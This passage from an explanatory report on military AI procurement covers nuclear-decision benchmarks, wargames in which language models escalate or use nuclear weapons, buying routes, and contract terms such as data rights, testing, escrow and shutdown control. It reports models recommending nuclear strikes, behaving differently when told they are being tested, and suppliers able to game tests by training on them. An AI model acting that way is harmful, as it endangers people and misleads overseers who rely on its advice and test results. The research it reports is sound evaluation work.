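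The best measurements of inconsistency come from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the team varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight frontier models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once could not have known that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

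Buyers can make a model more consistent by lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its text is, but that does not make its advice better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, yet it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a group of officers would have been more consistent.

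### Wargame experiments on escalation

Several teams have tested what language models do when they run a country in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The team ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack).

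Rivera and colleagues scored each action from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. In the neutral world, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear actions were rare, making up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2.0's in any scenario, but they made up about 7% of actions by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. The researchers called the work a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

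Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario to see whether users could reduce the escalation themselves. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs for each change. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57% and reduced nuclear actions to zero. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

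This result is encouraging for careful users, but it also means that fewer than 50 words of instruction can more than halve the score, and a careless or aggressive instruction might raise it just as much. The experiment also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved simultaneously, each announcing an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

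GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have judged it the most restrained of the three models. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's move to the maximum. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

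A model's decisions can depend on the language of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to decide whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that could not retaliate. In a version where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language tested. The set-up pushed hard towards a launch, because it presented the decision as a move in a game, told the model that its leaders expected to win, and made a strike a certain victory. The difference between languages still matters for allies who share a model, because tests in English may not predict how it will behave for staff who use it in Japanese.

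It is much less clear whether any of this predicts real use. League and Dawson simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers in which the models set their own aims, and both sides avoided war. They also avoided it when one side was given extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause escalation more than the model's disposition does, but acknowledge that their few runs cannot settle the matter. Panda and Reddie instead favour the explanation that models learn from a literature full of threats and resolve, with few examples of restraint. They add that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people behave in a crisis.

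Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, reports on simulations with more concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Jensen and colleagues also found that every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation, although they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22%.

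The gap between 2% and 95% arises partly because the first figure counts decisions and the second counts games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions per game. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, scenarios and options, which is a good reason not to apply any of these percentages to a real headquarters. There, a model would more likely draft options for officers who have other information and make the decision themselves. None of these experiments measured how a model's advice changes what officers decide.

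The results change easily, and that finding deserves more weight. A deadline, an objective, a language, a temperature setting or a few words of instruction each produced a large change in at least one model, and Chupilkin found that mentioning a test made models less willing to start a war. A force that tests a model with one set of prompts therefore learns little about how the model will respond to another.

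Matlin (2026) concludes in *Position* that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One of his concerns is that models may both choose the moves and describe what happens next, so an error in the description becomes part of the simulated world. This concern also applies to the experiments on escalation, including that of Rivera and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 wrote the consequences. Matlin would still use open-ended games to look for failures in models that influence decisions. That seems the safest use of the present evidence, because a failure found in a game is worth investigating even if nobody knows how often it would occur in a war.

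### What it costs to leave a useful system idle

A force that knows all this may stop trusting its software altogether, which can also do harm. That harm is harder to find in the record because armed forces investigate shootdowns but seldom investigate warnings that nobody used. The 28 deaths at Dhahran, where a Patriot battery failed to stop one Scud, give some idea of how serious it can be. If a commander had switched off every Patriot battery after the loss of the Tornado in 2003, the Navy pilot whom a Patriot killed later in the campaign would have been saved, but troops on the ground would have been exposed to missile attacks like the one at Dhahran.

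The trade-off is less dramatic for the tank-finding software, but it is easier to calculate. The software found nine tanks out of ten and raised about 500 false alarms. Suppose that analysts working without it find six. If they need five seconds to dismiss each false alarm, finding the three extra tanks takes them about 42 minutes longer. A brigade preparing to advance would probably accept that delay, but a crew with two minutes to decide could not. An analyst who remembers only the false alarms may turn the software off in both situations.

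Keay makes a similar case for simulation, arguing that planners who refuse to use AI would have to rely on narrower evidence and smaller samples in a field where mistakes are catastrophic. The argument is persuasive only if simulated crises resemble real ones closely enough to count as evidence, which is disputed.

Daniels wants military education to give personnel "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt" and users' experience to reach developers faster. Leidos, a defence contractor, was among the companies that supported his report, and such companies gain when forces use more AI. His recommendation is still sound where a unit has good records of when its software works. A crew whose records show that the tank-finder fails in snow can switch it off in January and use it again in April, instead of guessing when to trust it.

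## How should a force decide what to ask for and which buying route to take?

Officials first need to check that the job calls for AI. If it does, they can state the conditions in which a system must work and the errors they will accept. Doing this before buying settles much of the question of when the system can be relied on. A crew using AI to find tanks can also learn this from its records, but only after the force has paid for the system.

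### Does the job need AI?

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that officials ask why they want the AI, whether they could achieve the same objective without it, and whether the force can realistically use it within its laws, policies and resources. Buyers can easily skip these questions, because suppliers sometimes add AI to products bought for other purposes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, acquired software to track building maintenance and the vendor included a chatbot the agency had not asked for. Buyers get upgrades quickly this way, but GAO warns that a purchase without terms on AI can lead to unexpected costs and "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

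An AI system also has to be better than the tools the buyer already has. The Department of Veterans Affairs paid for software called SoKat, which searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The department dropped it in January 2023, before full use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Staff recorded no lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

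The US Air Force has a guidebook, written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that helps teams work out the causes of a problem before they look for a solution. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) considers it the most structured process available to programme managers in any of the services. But the guidebook is informal advice, and offices follow it inconsistently.

Suppose small drones have attacked a supply depot, and its commander asks for "an AI system that protects us from drones". Officials first find out what is going wrong. If the drones mostly hit fuel lorries parked in the open, nets and shelters may do more good for less money. If the depot's radar detects the drones but also reports every passing bird, there is a specific use for machine learning, which is telling drones from birds. Suppliers can help with this analysis because they know what the technology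 can do, but they also want a sale. Goussac and Boulanin warn that close collaboration can lead to industry shaping the requirement.

### Turning a wish into a requirement

Suppose the depot's officials conclude that they do need a detector that learns from data. "Protects us from drones" is no use to a supplier or a tester, since nobody could say whether a product had met it. The officials might write this instead:

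| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What must it detect? | Quadcopters and small fixed-wing drones, including those that emit no radio signal |
| How many may it miss? | It alerts the guard before the drone comes within 1.5 km on at least 95% of approaches |
| How many false alarms? | An average of no more than two a day, at the same alert threshold |
| What is the operating envelope? | Day and night, from -20 to 40°C, in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, among flocks of birds and under jamming of satellite navigation |
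| What happens outside it? | The display warns the guard that detection is unreliable |
| What happens if communications fail? | The sensor keeps working and sounds a local alarm, the command post's display marks its picture as out of date within five seconds, and no interceptor launches automatically |

The figures should come from the depot's needs. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.5 km in 75 seconds, which is enough time if the guards need a minute to reach shelter. The officials count false alarms per day because, as with the tank-finder, a low percentage can still mean many alarms. If the radar tracks 10,000 objects in a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 14 minutes. The words "at the same alert threshold" prevent a supplier from meeting the limit on misses with a sensitive setting and the limit on false alarms with a less sensitive one.

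Proving a requirement costs money too. Testers need 59 approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of drones. If officials tighten the limit to 1%, the number rises to 299. Testers would have to repeat the flights at night, in rain and under jamming to have the same confidence in each condition. A stricter limit is therefore worth setting only if the force will pay to test it.

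Developers often cannot predict a model's accuracy before they train it, so the first figures may be wrong. Maven's history suggests that a small trial purchase would let a buyer find realistic figures before spending heavily. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image analysis, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the project without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to account for what they delivered each week, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They also gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. Maven still became the Pentagon's main decision-support system, so a missing requirement need not cause a project to fail, but it did weaken the government's position with its suppliers.

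Buyers also need to record what they learn about the conditions in which a system works reliably. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Its staff noticed that the model was poor at telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might not have known about these problems.

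### The American buying routes

The US buying routes cover different parts of a purchase, so one purchase can combine several. A commercial solutions opening is a way to find suppliers, an other transaction agreement is a legal form of deal, and the Software Acquisition Pathway provides rules for managing a programme.

| Route | How it works | Attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional programme | Officials fix the requirement early and award a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rulebook | A deliberate decision, with terms written for the need | Delay |
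| Software Acquisition Pathway | A team plans, fields a first usable version and improves it in short cycles with users | Suits software that changes often | Uneven guidance on AI |
| Other transaction agreement | The Pentagon negotiates research, prototypes or follow-on production, mostly outside the rulebook | Draws in companies that rarely sell to government | Less accountability and transparency |
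| Commercial solutions opening | The Pentagon invites companies to offer commercial technology for a stated need | Quick access to existing products | Products may be less ready than they look |
| Order under an existing contract | Officials use terms and prices that someone has already negotiated | A fast start | Little room to add terms on AI |

Delay is a serious problem on the traditional route. GAO found in its 2026 assessment that the largest weapon programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. That average doesn't predict how long a drone detector would take, but leaders at Veterans Affairs said that even an ordinary contract under the rulebook can take two years to award. In November 2025 Hegseth made "speed to capability" the guiding principle of Pentagon buying, according to *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform* (Lehrer,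 Sopcisak and colleagues, 2025).

Choosing a faster buying route does not make immature technology ready. Programmes in the Pentagon's "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and fielding are meant to finish within five years, but GAO found that some entered with technologies that needed longer. GAO reported separately that the Army's augmented-reality headset for close combat still has no operational capability after three acquisition efforts in eight years.

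Replicator is a closer parallel, because it bought autonomous systems through commercial solutions openings. In August 2023 the Pentagon set out to field several thousand cheap systems within 18 to 24 months. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), relaying *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes repeated setbacks. Some drones were unfinished, or still only concepts, when officials chose them. In exercises, software often failed to identify targets or coordinate vehicles, and a Pentagon analysis found that many systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed satellite navigation and communications. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, whose company sells such systems, thought the programme could have been clearer but was not that bad overall. Officials expected jamming in a Pacific war, so a stated operating envelope could have exposed the vulnerability to it before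 they chose the systems.

Other transaction agreements give both sides more freedom over intellectual property and spare companies the special accounting systems that government contracts can require. In July 2025 the Pentagon used them for deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Using an existing contract can be even faster, but it restricts what a buyer can ask for. FEMA used one to meet a deadline for a tool that helps towns plan for disasters, but could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Officials who write their requirements first can check whether a buying route allows those requirements.

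Software can also be slow to reach users after a quick contract. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks, while the January AI strategy calls for new models within 30 days of release.

Buyers must also choose between a product, which the force owns or licenses and runs, and a service, in which the supplier keeps providing and updating the AI. Most of the agreements GAO examined were for services. GAO says a service is often preferable because AI needs continuing assessment. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems said the supplier's service affected results more than the algorithm did.

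The cost can be very high, however. The Army received proposals of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI that helps to find targets from the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle. Licences for the fleet would have cost over $500 million a year, in addition to the price of the vehicles, and the Army refused. The depot in the example might choose a mixture, buying a detector that runs on site without a link to the supplier and paying separately for updates.

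### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO's examples come from the broadest public review of how US agencies buy AI. Between October 2024 and April 2026 its staff studied 13 acquisitions in depth and analysed 44 related contracts and agreements. Four of the acquisitions were military: Maven, the XM-30's targeting software, an Air Force chatbot, and Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the Army. The others belonged to Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. GAO also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce, and it sorted the difficulties that officials described into six areas:

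- *Experts.* Veterans Affairs staff struggled to set criteria for comparing bids because they lacked technical specialists.
- *Data and intellectual property.* FEMA could not share its damage assessments with other federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary rights.
- *Time frames and contract methods.* Project Linchpin's officials said that five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI.
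- *Requirements and contract terms.* Maven's early contracts are the clearest example.
- *Testing.* Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.
- *Price.* Buyers often budget for training a model and overlook the computing infrastructure that it needs afterwards.

All five agencies reported all six difficulties, but this agreement partly reflects GAO's method. GAO first picked out the problems that most of the agencies had raised and then checked them with the rest. It chose the 13 cases for variety, so they do not represent federal purchases as a whole, and much of the evidence is officials' own accounts. The review shows which problems a buyer should expect but not how often each one causes a purchase to fail. GAO says it is too soon to tell which buying approach works best in which circumstances.

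None of the four agencies that made the purchases required staff to record lessons systematically, and officials said they each had to work out how to buy AI on their own. GAO's main recommendation was that all four, including the Pentagon, start collecting lessons and useful contract clauses and share them through a common repository. The agencies agreed.

### Where the software pathway leaves gaps

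The Software Acquisition Pathway looks like the natural route for AI, and the Pentagon directs software-intensive programmes to use it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* reports that weapon programmes are also making more use of modern software methods outside the pathway. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway's rules give a programme office enough direction. They took two imaginary programmes through the planning phase. One was an AI system, for use where communications are poor, that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software for planning fuel-efficient flights. Any difficulty that appeared only with the AI system probably came from the AI rather than from the pathway in general.

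For the targeting system, they rated the guidance in five areas as explicit, partial or absent. Only testing earned "explicit", and that rating depended on supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office. A team that did not find them could fall back on tests meant for conventional software. The other four areas were partial:

- *Data.* No rule sets minimum standards for labelling training data or recording where it came from.
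- *Security and traceability.* The rules on cybersecurity are strong, but they do not require a record linking each release to the data and model weights behind it. After a bad recommendation, the team might be unable to tell poisoned data from a software attack.
- *Updates.* The rules call for monitoring but do not say how far performance may fall before someone must retrain or reapprove the model.
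- *Human oversight.* The Pentagon has principles on the subject, but the pathway has no checkpoint at which a programme must show that it has applied them.

The same rules were generally enough for the flight planner. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch for AI within the pathway, with standard documents that include these items.

One author, who has experience of defence buying, made all the ratings, and another expert might draw the line between "explicit" and "partial" differently. The study covers the rules as they stood in November 2025, before the AI strategy and NSPM-11. It examined documents rather than real programmes, and an experienced office may already fill the gaps. Buyers can still use the findings as a checklist without waiting for reform. For example, the depot's officials could require a record of the data and weights behind each release, and a new assessment whenever the system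 misses more than 8% of drones in the monthly check flights.

### Britain, Ukraine and Project Agincourt

Britain has tried to reform the whole process through the Ministry of Defence's Integrated Procurement Model, the 2024 policy that made spiral development the default. To prevent haste at the start, the model has experts challenge plans before a programme begins and gives government scientists a stronger role in judging whether a technology is viable. It also involves industry earlier and favours products that can sell abroad. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the model does not cover how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI fit into it, though its early checks could be used to apply them. The model's three-year and five-year limits are targets, not evidence that programmes now meet them.

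Ukraine lets units buy for themselves. Its government set up Brave1 in April 2023 to connect soldiers, companies and investors. The scheme now includes an online market with over 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, ground robots and surveillance systems. Ruzic (2026) reports in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, that Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, while developers work close to the units and update software under fire. A unit that chooses its own drone needs a much shorter requirement, because the buyers are also the users and will know within days whether the drone works.

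Products on Brave1 must reportedly still pass a legal and ethical review before they receive funding or enter the market, though little is public about how the review works. Ukraine's government has said it does not plan to regulate AI in defence, because it wants to innovate quickly.

Hegseth drew on Ukraine's experience when he announced Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026. The project is a trial of what he calls "warfighting acquisition", in which soldiers, engineers and companies develop systems together in rapid cycles and spending decisions move closer to front-line units. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote on 19 October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk. They want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to be able to choose different mixes of equipment.

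It is too early to judge the results. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. Most of the money and purchasing appear likely to stay with the existing services, and some of the powers Hegseth described may need new legislation, according to the National Law Review. The project is also meant to prepare for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

Agincourt can copy Brave1's short cycles, but it lacks the conditions that made them work. Ruzic, who wants the United States to learn from Ukraine, accepts that Ukraine's system cannot serve as a peacetime model. The system depends on a threat to the country's existence, which leads the public to donate equipment, regulators to tolerate shortcuts and soldiers to accept personal risk. The war also lets developers test constantly under conditions that an exercise can only imitate, including real Russian jamming. Ruzic thinks other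 countries can adopt particular methods, such as placing engineers with units, creating a clear path from commercial product to military use and linking contracts to performance in combat. A force at peace would have to get its combat data from an ally at war, or rely on exercises in which a capable team plays the enemy.

### What the comparison with Russia and China can show

Ruzic argues that Western forces prioritise compliance when they buy, while Russia prioritises speed and learns from combat. His main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and has hit artillery, radars and air-defence launchers worth far more. Trackers using public sources had counted about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. When crews report a weakness, such as short range or a vulnerable radio link, the manufacturer responds within weeks. The drawbacks of this approach are poor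 reliability, little ethical oversight and dependence on smuggled Western parts.

In his account, China adopts commercial technology quickly. The state channels civilian AI research into military use, sets technical standards centrally and funds AI whether or not there is a war.

The evidence does not fully support these conclusions. The Lancet's reported hit rate of 77.7% is Russia's own claim, and secrecy hides its failures. Ruzic deduced the Chinese model from exercises, official papers and military writing because outsiders cannot see how China's buying system works. The model therefore shows what China may intend, not how quickly or well it buys. He also compares the five to ten years that a Western programme takes from concept to deployment with the 6 to 18 months that an adversary takes to adapt, but adapting a weapon already in service should be quicker than creating one in any country.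 Still, the Lancet shows that a force can gain from improving a cheap weapon quickly, even under sanctions.

### Can battlefield feedback replace paperwork?

Goussac and Boulanin believe that states can buy faster and still keep their legal and safety commitments if they build those commitments into the new procedures. A force can use talks with suppliers to ask whether the AI is necessary. It can also make a named person accountable for the decision to continue in each development cycle, and pay independent experts to check the assurances it demands from suppliers. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states write their commitments into procurement rules, publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test methods, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. They reason that many design choices are hard to reverse after purchase, and that a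 supplier can build in safeguards more cheaply if it knows about them from the start.

This argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence of results to support it. Goussac and Boulanin reviewed policies and interviewed officials and experts, but found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments when they speed up buying. Frequent updates also complicate legal review, one of the main safeguards. Article 36 requires a review of a "new" weapon but doesn't define "new", so officials must decide which updates need another review.

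Ruzic doubts that better documents would help much. He argues that accuracy and reliability measured under controlled conditions poorly predict success against an enemy who adapts. He wants programme managers to report cost per effect, which is a programme's total cost divided by the results it achieves in battle. In his example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 munition that destroys one.

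The measure helps identify weapons that a force cannot risk losing, but the example makes the cheap munition look better than it is, because it assumes that every shot hits and leaves out the reconnaissance drone that finds the target. The measure also excludes harm. The school in Minab was on a target list, so a count of targets destroyed could have included that strike as a success. Ruzic would keep oversight, but he wants ethical review boards to decide within 72 hours instead of six months. He therefore disagrees with Goussac and Boulanin mainly about how long checks should take and what evidence should count most.

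The better kind of evidence depends on how often an error occurs. Suppose the depot's detector directs an interceptor in a war zone. If the enemy switches to a drone that the detector misses half the time, the guards will notice within days, long before an official could revise a requirement. But suppose the detector also mistakes one friendly drone in 1,000 for an enemy, and ten friendly drones pass each day. It will make that mistake about once every 100 days, so a 30-day combat trial has a 74% chance of showing no such error. Combat feedback also arrives only after the harm. Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril's drones after the drones failed in combat, but by then soldiers were already relying on them.

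A force can therefore use rapid feedback from users to adjust the list of enemy drones, the alert threshold and the software version. It should fix the limits on attacking friendly aircraft and civilians, and the response to lost communications, before the system reaches a unit, because users may not see those failures until someone dies. Officials also need to agree figures in advance if performance is to decide funding, as Project Agincourt promises. If one detector finds 95 drones in 100 with 40 false alarms a day and another finds 90 with one false alarm a day, officials who have set no limits can justify choosing either.

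## What should a contract for AI settle?

A requirement binds a supplier only if the contract includes it and sets out what happens when the product falls short. JSP 936, the AI directive of Britain's Ministry of Defence, tells officials to consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life. But the ministry's standard contract conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that they do not cover training data, model weights or configuration files.

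The gap matters more as buying gets faster. Since April 2026 the ministry has had a fast-track process that aims to buy software and AI in three months. Contracts worth over £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years to award. Officials on the fast track have little time to write new clauses, so CSIS wants the ministry to draft standard ones that every project can reuse. The CSIS brief gives no count of British AI contracts that went wrong for lack of such clauses, but it is a useful list of what to settle before signing.

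### Data and retraining

Suppose the supplier of the depot's drone detector trains it on recordings from the depot's own radar. A year later the enemy starts using a new drone, and the detector needs retraining. If the contract does not mention the labelled recordings or the detector's weights, the supplier may control both, and the force would then have to pay whatever the supplier asks for the retraining.

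Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, cites a 2006 GAO report which found that the US Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data on equipment including the C-17, F-22 and C-130J aircraft. This limited their freedom to change maintenance plans and save money. Trope explains that the Pentagon usually seeks the data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train users, but that these rights do not usually cover upgrades. That omission is more serious for machine learning, because retraining is the normal way to repair a fault.

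CSIS recommends separate terms for training data, weights, test data, operational data and configuration files. Few forces could afford to own all of these, and CSIS accepts that small companies may depend on keeping their intellectual property. The depot could settle for owning its recordings and labels and holding a licence that lets another company retrain the model.

The contract also needs to control what the supplier does with the force's data. Records of drones that a detector missed would be valuable to an enemy, and without such controls a supplier could use them to train products for other customers. The U.S. Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, covers part of this risk. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials want contractual guarantees that suppliers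 of approved AI coding tools will not use government data or prompts to train models outside the department.

### Testing, updates and records

A buyer without a right to test has to rely on the supplier's figures. The contract should give independent testers access to the model before and after the award, and let them keep their test cases secret, because a supplier that trained on those cases could raise its score without improving the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes independent testing of Claude, the language model made by the American company Anthropic. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

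Test results apply only to the version tested, so the supplier must also give notice before it changes the model. Retesting everything each time may be impractical. A guidebook from the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) lists reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and adds that frequent changes make testing harder. CSIS proposes a faster process for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same kind of operation. A new model design, a new kind of operation or a change in risk would still need full requalification.

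This distinction is sensible, but even routine retraining can do harm. The tank-finder, for example, improved overall but got worse at finding tanks under nets. The depot's contract could therefore require even routine updates to pass a short fixed test in each important condition, such as night, rain and jamming. It should also let the depot return to the previous version if the new one does worse.

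Version records help investigators identify which model failed. If the detector misses a drone on Tuesday night and the supplier updates it on Wednesday, investigators without a record may test the wrong model. The Pentagon's September instruction requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Harper reports that this record becomes part of a package of evidence similar to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. According to ExecutiveGov, the instruction also requires these bills of materials for custom and commercial software, and risk assessments of third-party components that cover possible foreign influence.

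These duties partly fill the gap in traceability that Lugo and Davis found. But the wording Harper quotes concerns AI that helps to write or test software, so it may not cover the radar recordings behind a drone detector. The instruction governs Pentagon organisations, so a buyer who wants a supplier to keep the same records needs to put that duty in the contract.

### Performance and price over time

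A drone detector that passes its tests on delivery can get worse when the enemy changes its drones. CSIS recommends that the contract state which conditions prompt a decision on retraining and who makes that decision. It also recommends a protected budget for monitoring and retraining, since suppliers and officials otherwise treat them as optional.

A trigger for reassessing a system needs enough data to separate a real decline from bad luck. The depot's officials planned to reassess the detector whenever it missed more than 8% of drones in the monthly check flights. If there are 25 flights a month, three misses set off the trigger. A detector with a miss rate of 5%, the most allowed, would set it off by bad luck in about one month in eight, while one whose miss rate had doubled to 10% would escape notice in 54% of months. Pooling four months of flights would cut the chance of a false trigger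 to 6% and raise the chance of catching the decline to 68%, but officials would wait longer for the result. If the contract gives only the percentage, the buyer and supplier could end up arguing about whether three misses were bad luck.

A supplier can guarantee 95% detection for a fixed list of drones, but it has no basis for promising the same for drones that do not exist yet. For those, it can commit to delivering a retrained model within, say, two weeks of receiving recordings of a new drone.

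Paying per use looks cheap in peacetime, but the bill can rise sharply in a crisis. A headquarters that pays 2 cents for a model to summarise a report, and receives 20,000 reports a day, would spend $400 a day. If war tripled the number of reports and the staff switched to an agent that processed each one ten times while checking it against others, the daily bill would rise to $12,000. The finance office might then ration the software just when commanders need it most. A flat licence avoids this, but the force pays even when the software is idle, as the Army would have done with the XM-30's targeting software. A mixed contract could set a flat fee for normal use, an agreed price for a surge and a guaranteed share of the supplier's computing capacity. It should also let the force test the system without paying the full price for each query, because otherwise the force would have to weigh every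 extra test against its budget.

### Changing supplier and paying for failure

Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier that makes changing to another slow or costly. It can develop even without a restrictive clause in the contract, as a unit's data, staff habits and connected software come to fit one product. CSIS proposes common software interfaces, tools to export data, and enough documentation to run the model elsewhere. It also proposes escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the model's training data, weights and configuration files, and releases them if the supplier fails or refuses access.

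Escrow should work for the depot's detector, which is small. A frontier laboratory will be more reluctant to deposit its model's weights, which are its most valuable asset, and a force that received them would still need the computers and engineers to run them. Two models that share a common interface are still not interchangeable. The wargame experiments showed that a few words of instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so prompts written for one model need testing again on another.

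The contract should also say how long a supplier must keep working during a dispute. Under the main US procurement rulebook, a disputes clause requires contractors to keep working until officials or courts settle a claim. Trope thinks this is probably one reason Google did not cancel its work on Project Maven when over 3,000 employees asked it to. The clause could not prevent Google from later choosing not to seek follow-on contracts. Agreements known as "other transactions" mostly fall outside the rulebook, so a buyer who uses one may have to negotiate a similar duty and a notice period before the supplier can leave.

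The contract should also settle who pays when the detector fails, for example if it misses a drone that burns four fuel lorries. A small company could not pay for every loss in a war, and a large one would raise its price to cover the risk. A workable contract might make the supplier refund fees and fix the model at its own expense if the model misses the agreed figures inside its operating envelope. The force would bear the loss if it used the detector outside that envelope or ignored its alarms.

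A contract should have a separate clause on faults in government data. Before the strike in Minab, Palantir and some of Maven's users apparently had different ideas about who should check for outdated intelligence. A contract that assigned that job to one of them could have exposed the disagreement earlier. Whoever pays, the supplier should have to give investigators its logs and access to its engineers.

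### The newest model within 30 days

Beyond these ordinary terms, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires access to the newest models within 30 days of public release and permission for any lawful use. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* explains that the strategy makes the 30-day deadline, or "AI model parity", a primary criterion in future purchases. The deadline is meant to stop troops from using worse AI than the public can buy. The strategy also calls for modular designs, so that a force can replace one component without replacing the rest.

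The rule leaves less time for retesting. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than patch it like ordinary software, so testers face a new system with each release. A contract can help by giving testers access before the public release. It can also require the supplier to offer the new model within 30 days and to keep the old one available until the force decides to switch.

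The strategy directed the department to choose models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also gave the department 180 days to add the "any lawful use" wording to every contract for AI services. Holland & Knight warned that this could conflict with the safety restrictions and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI.

### Who can switch a system off?

NSPM-11, the president's memorandum of June 2026, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that after delivery no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's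 policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

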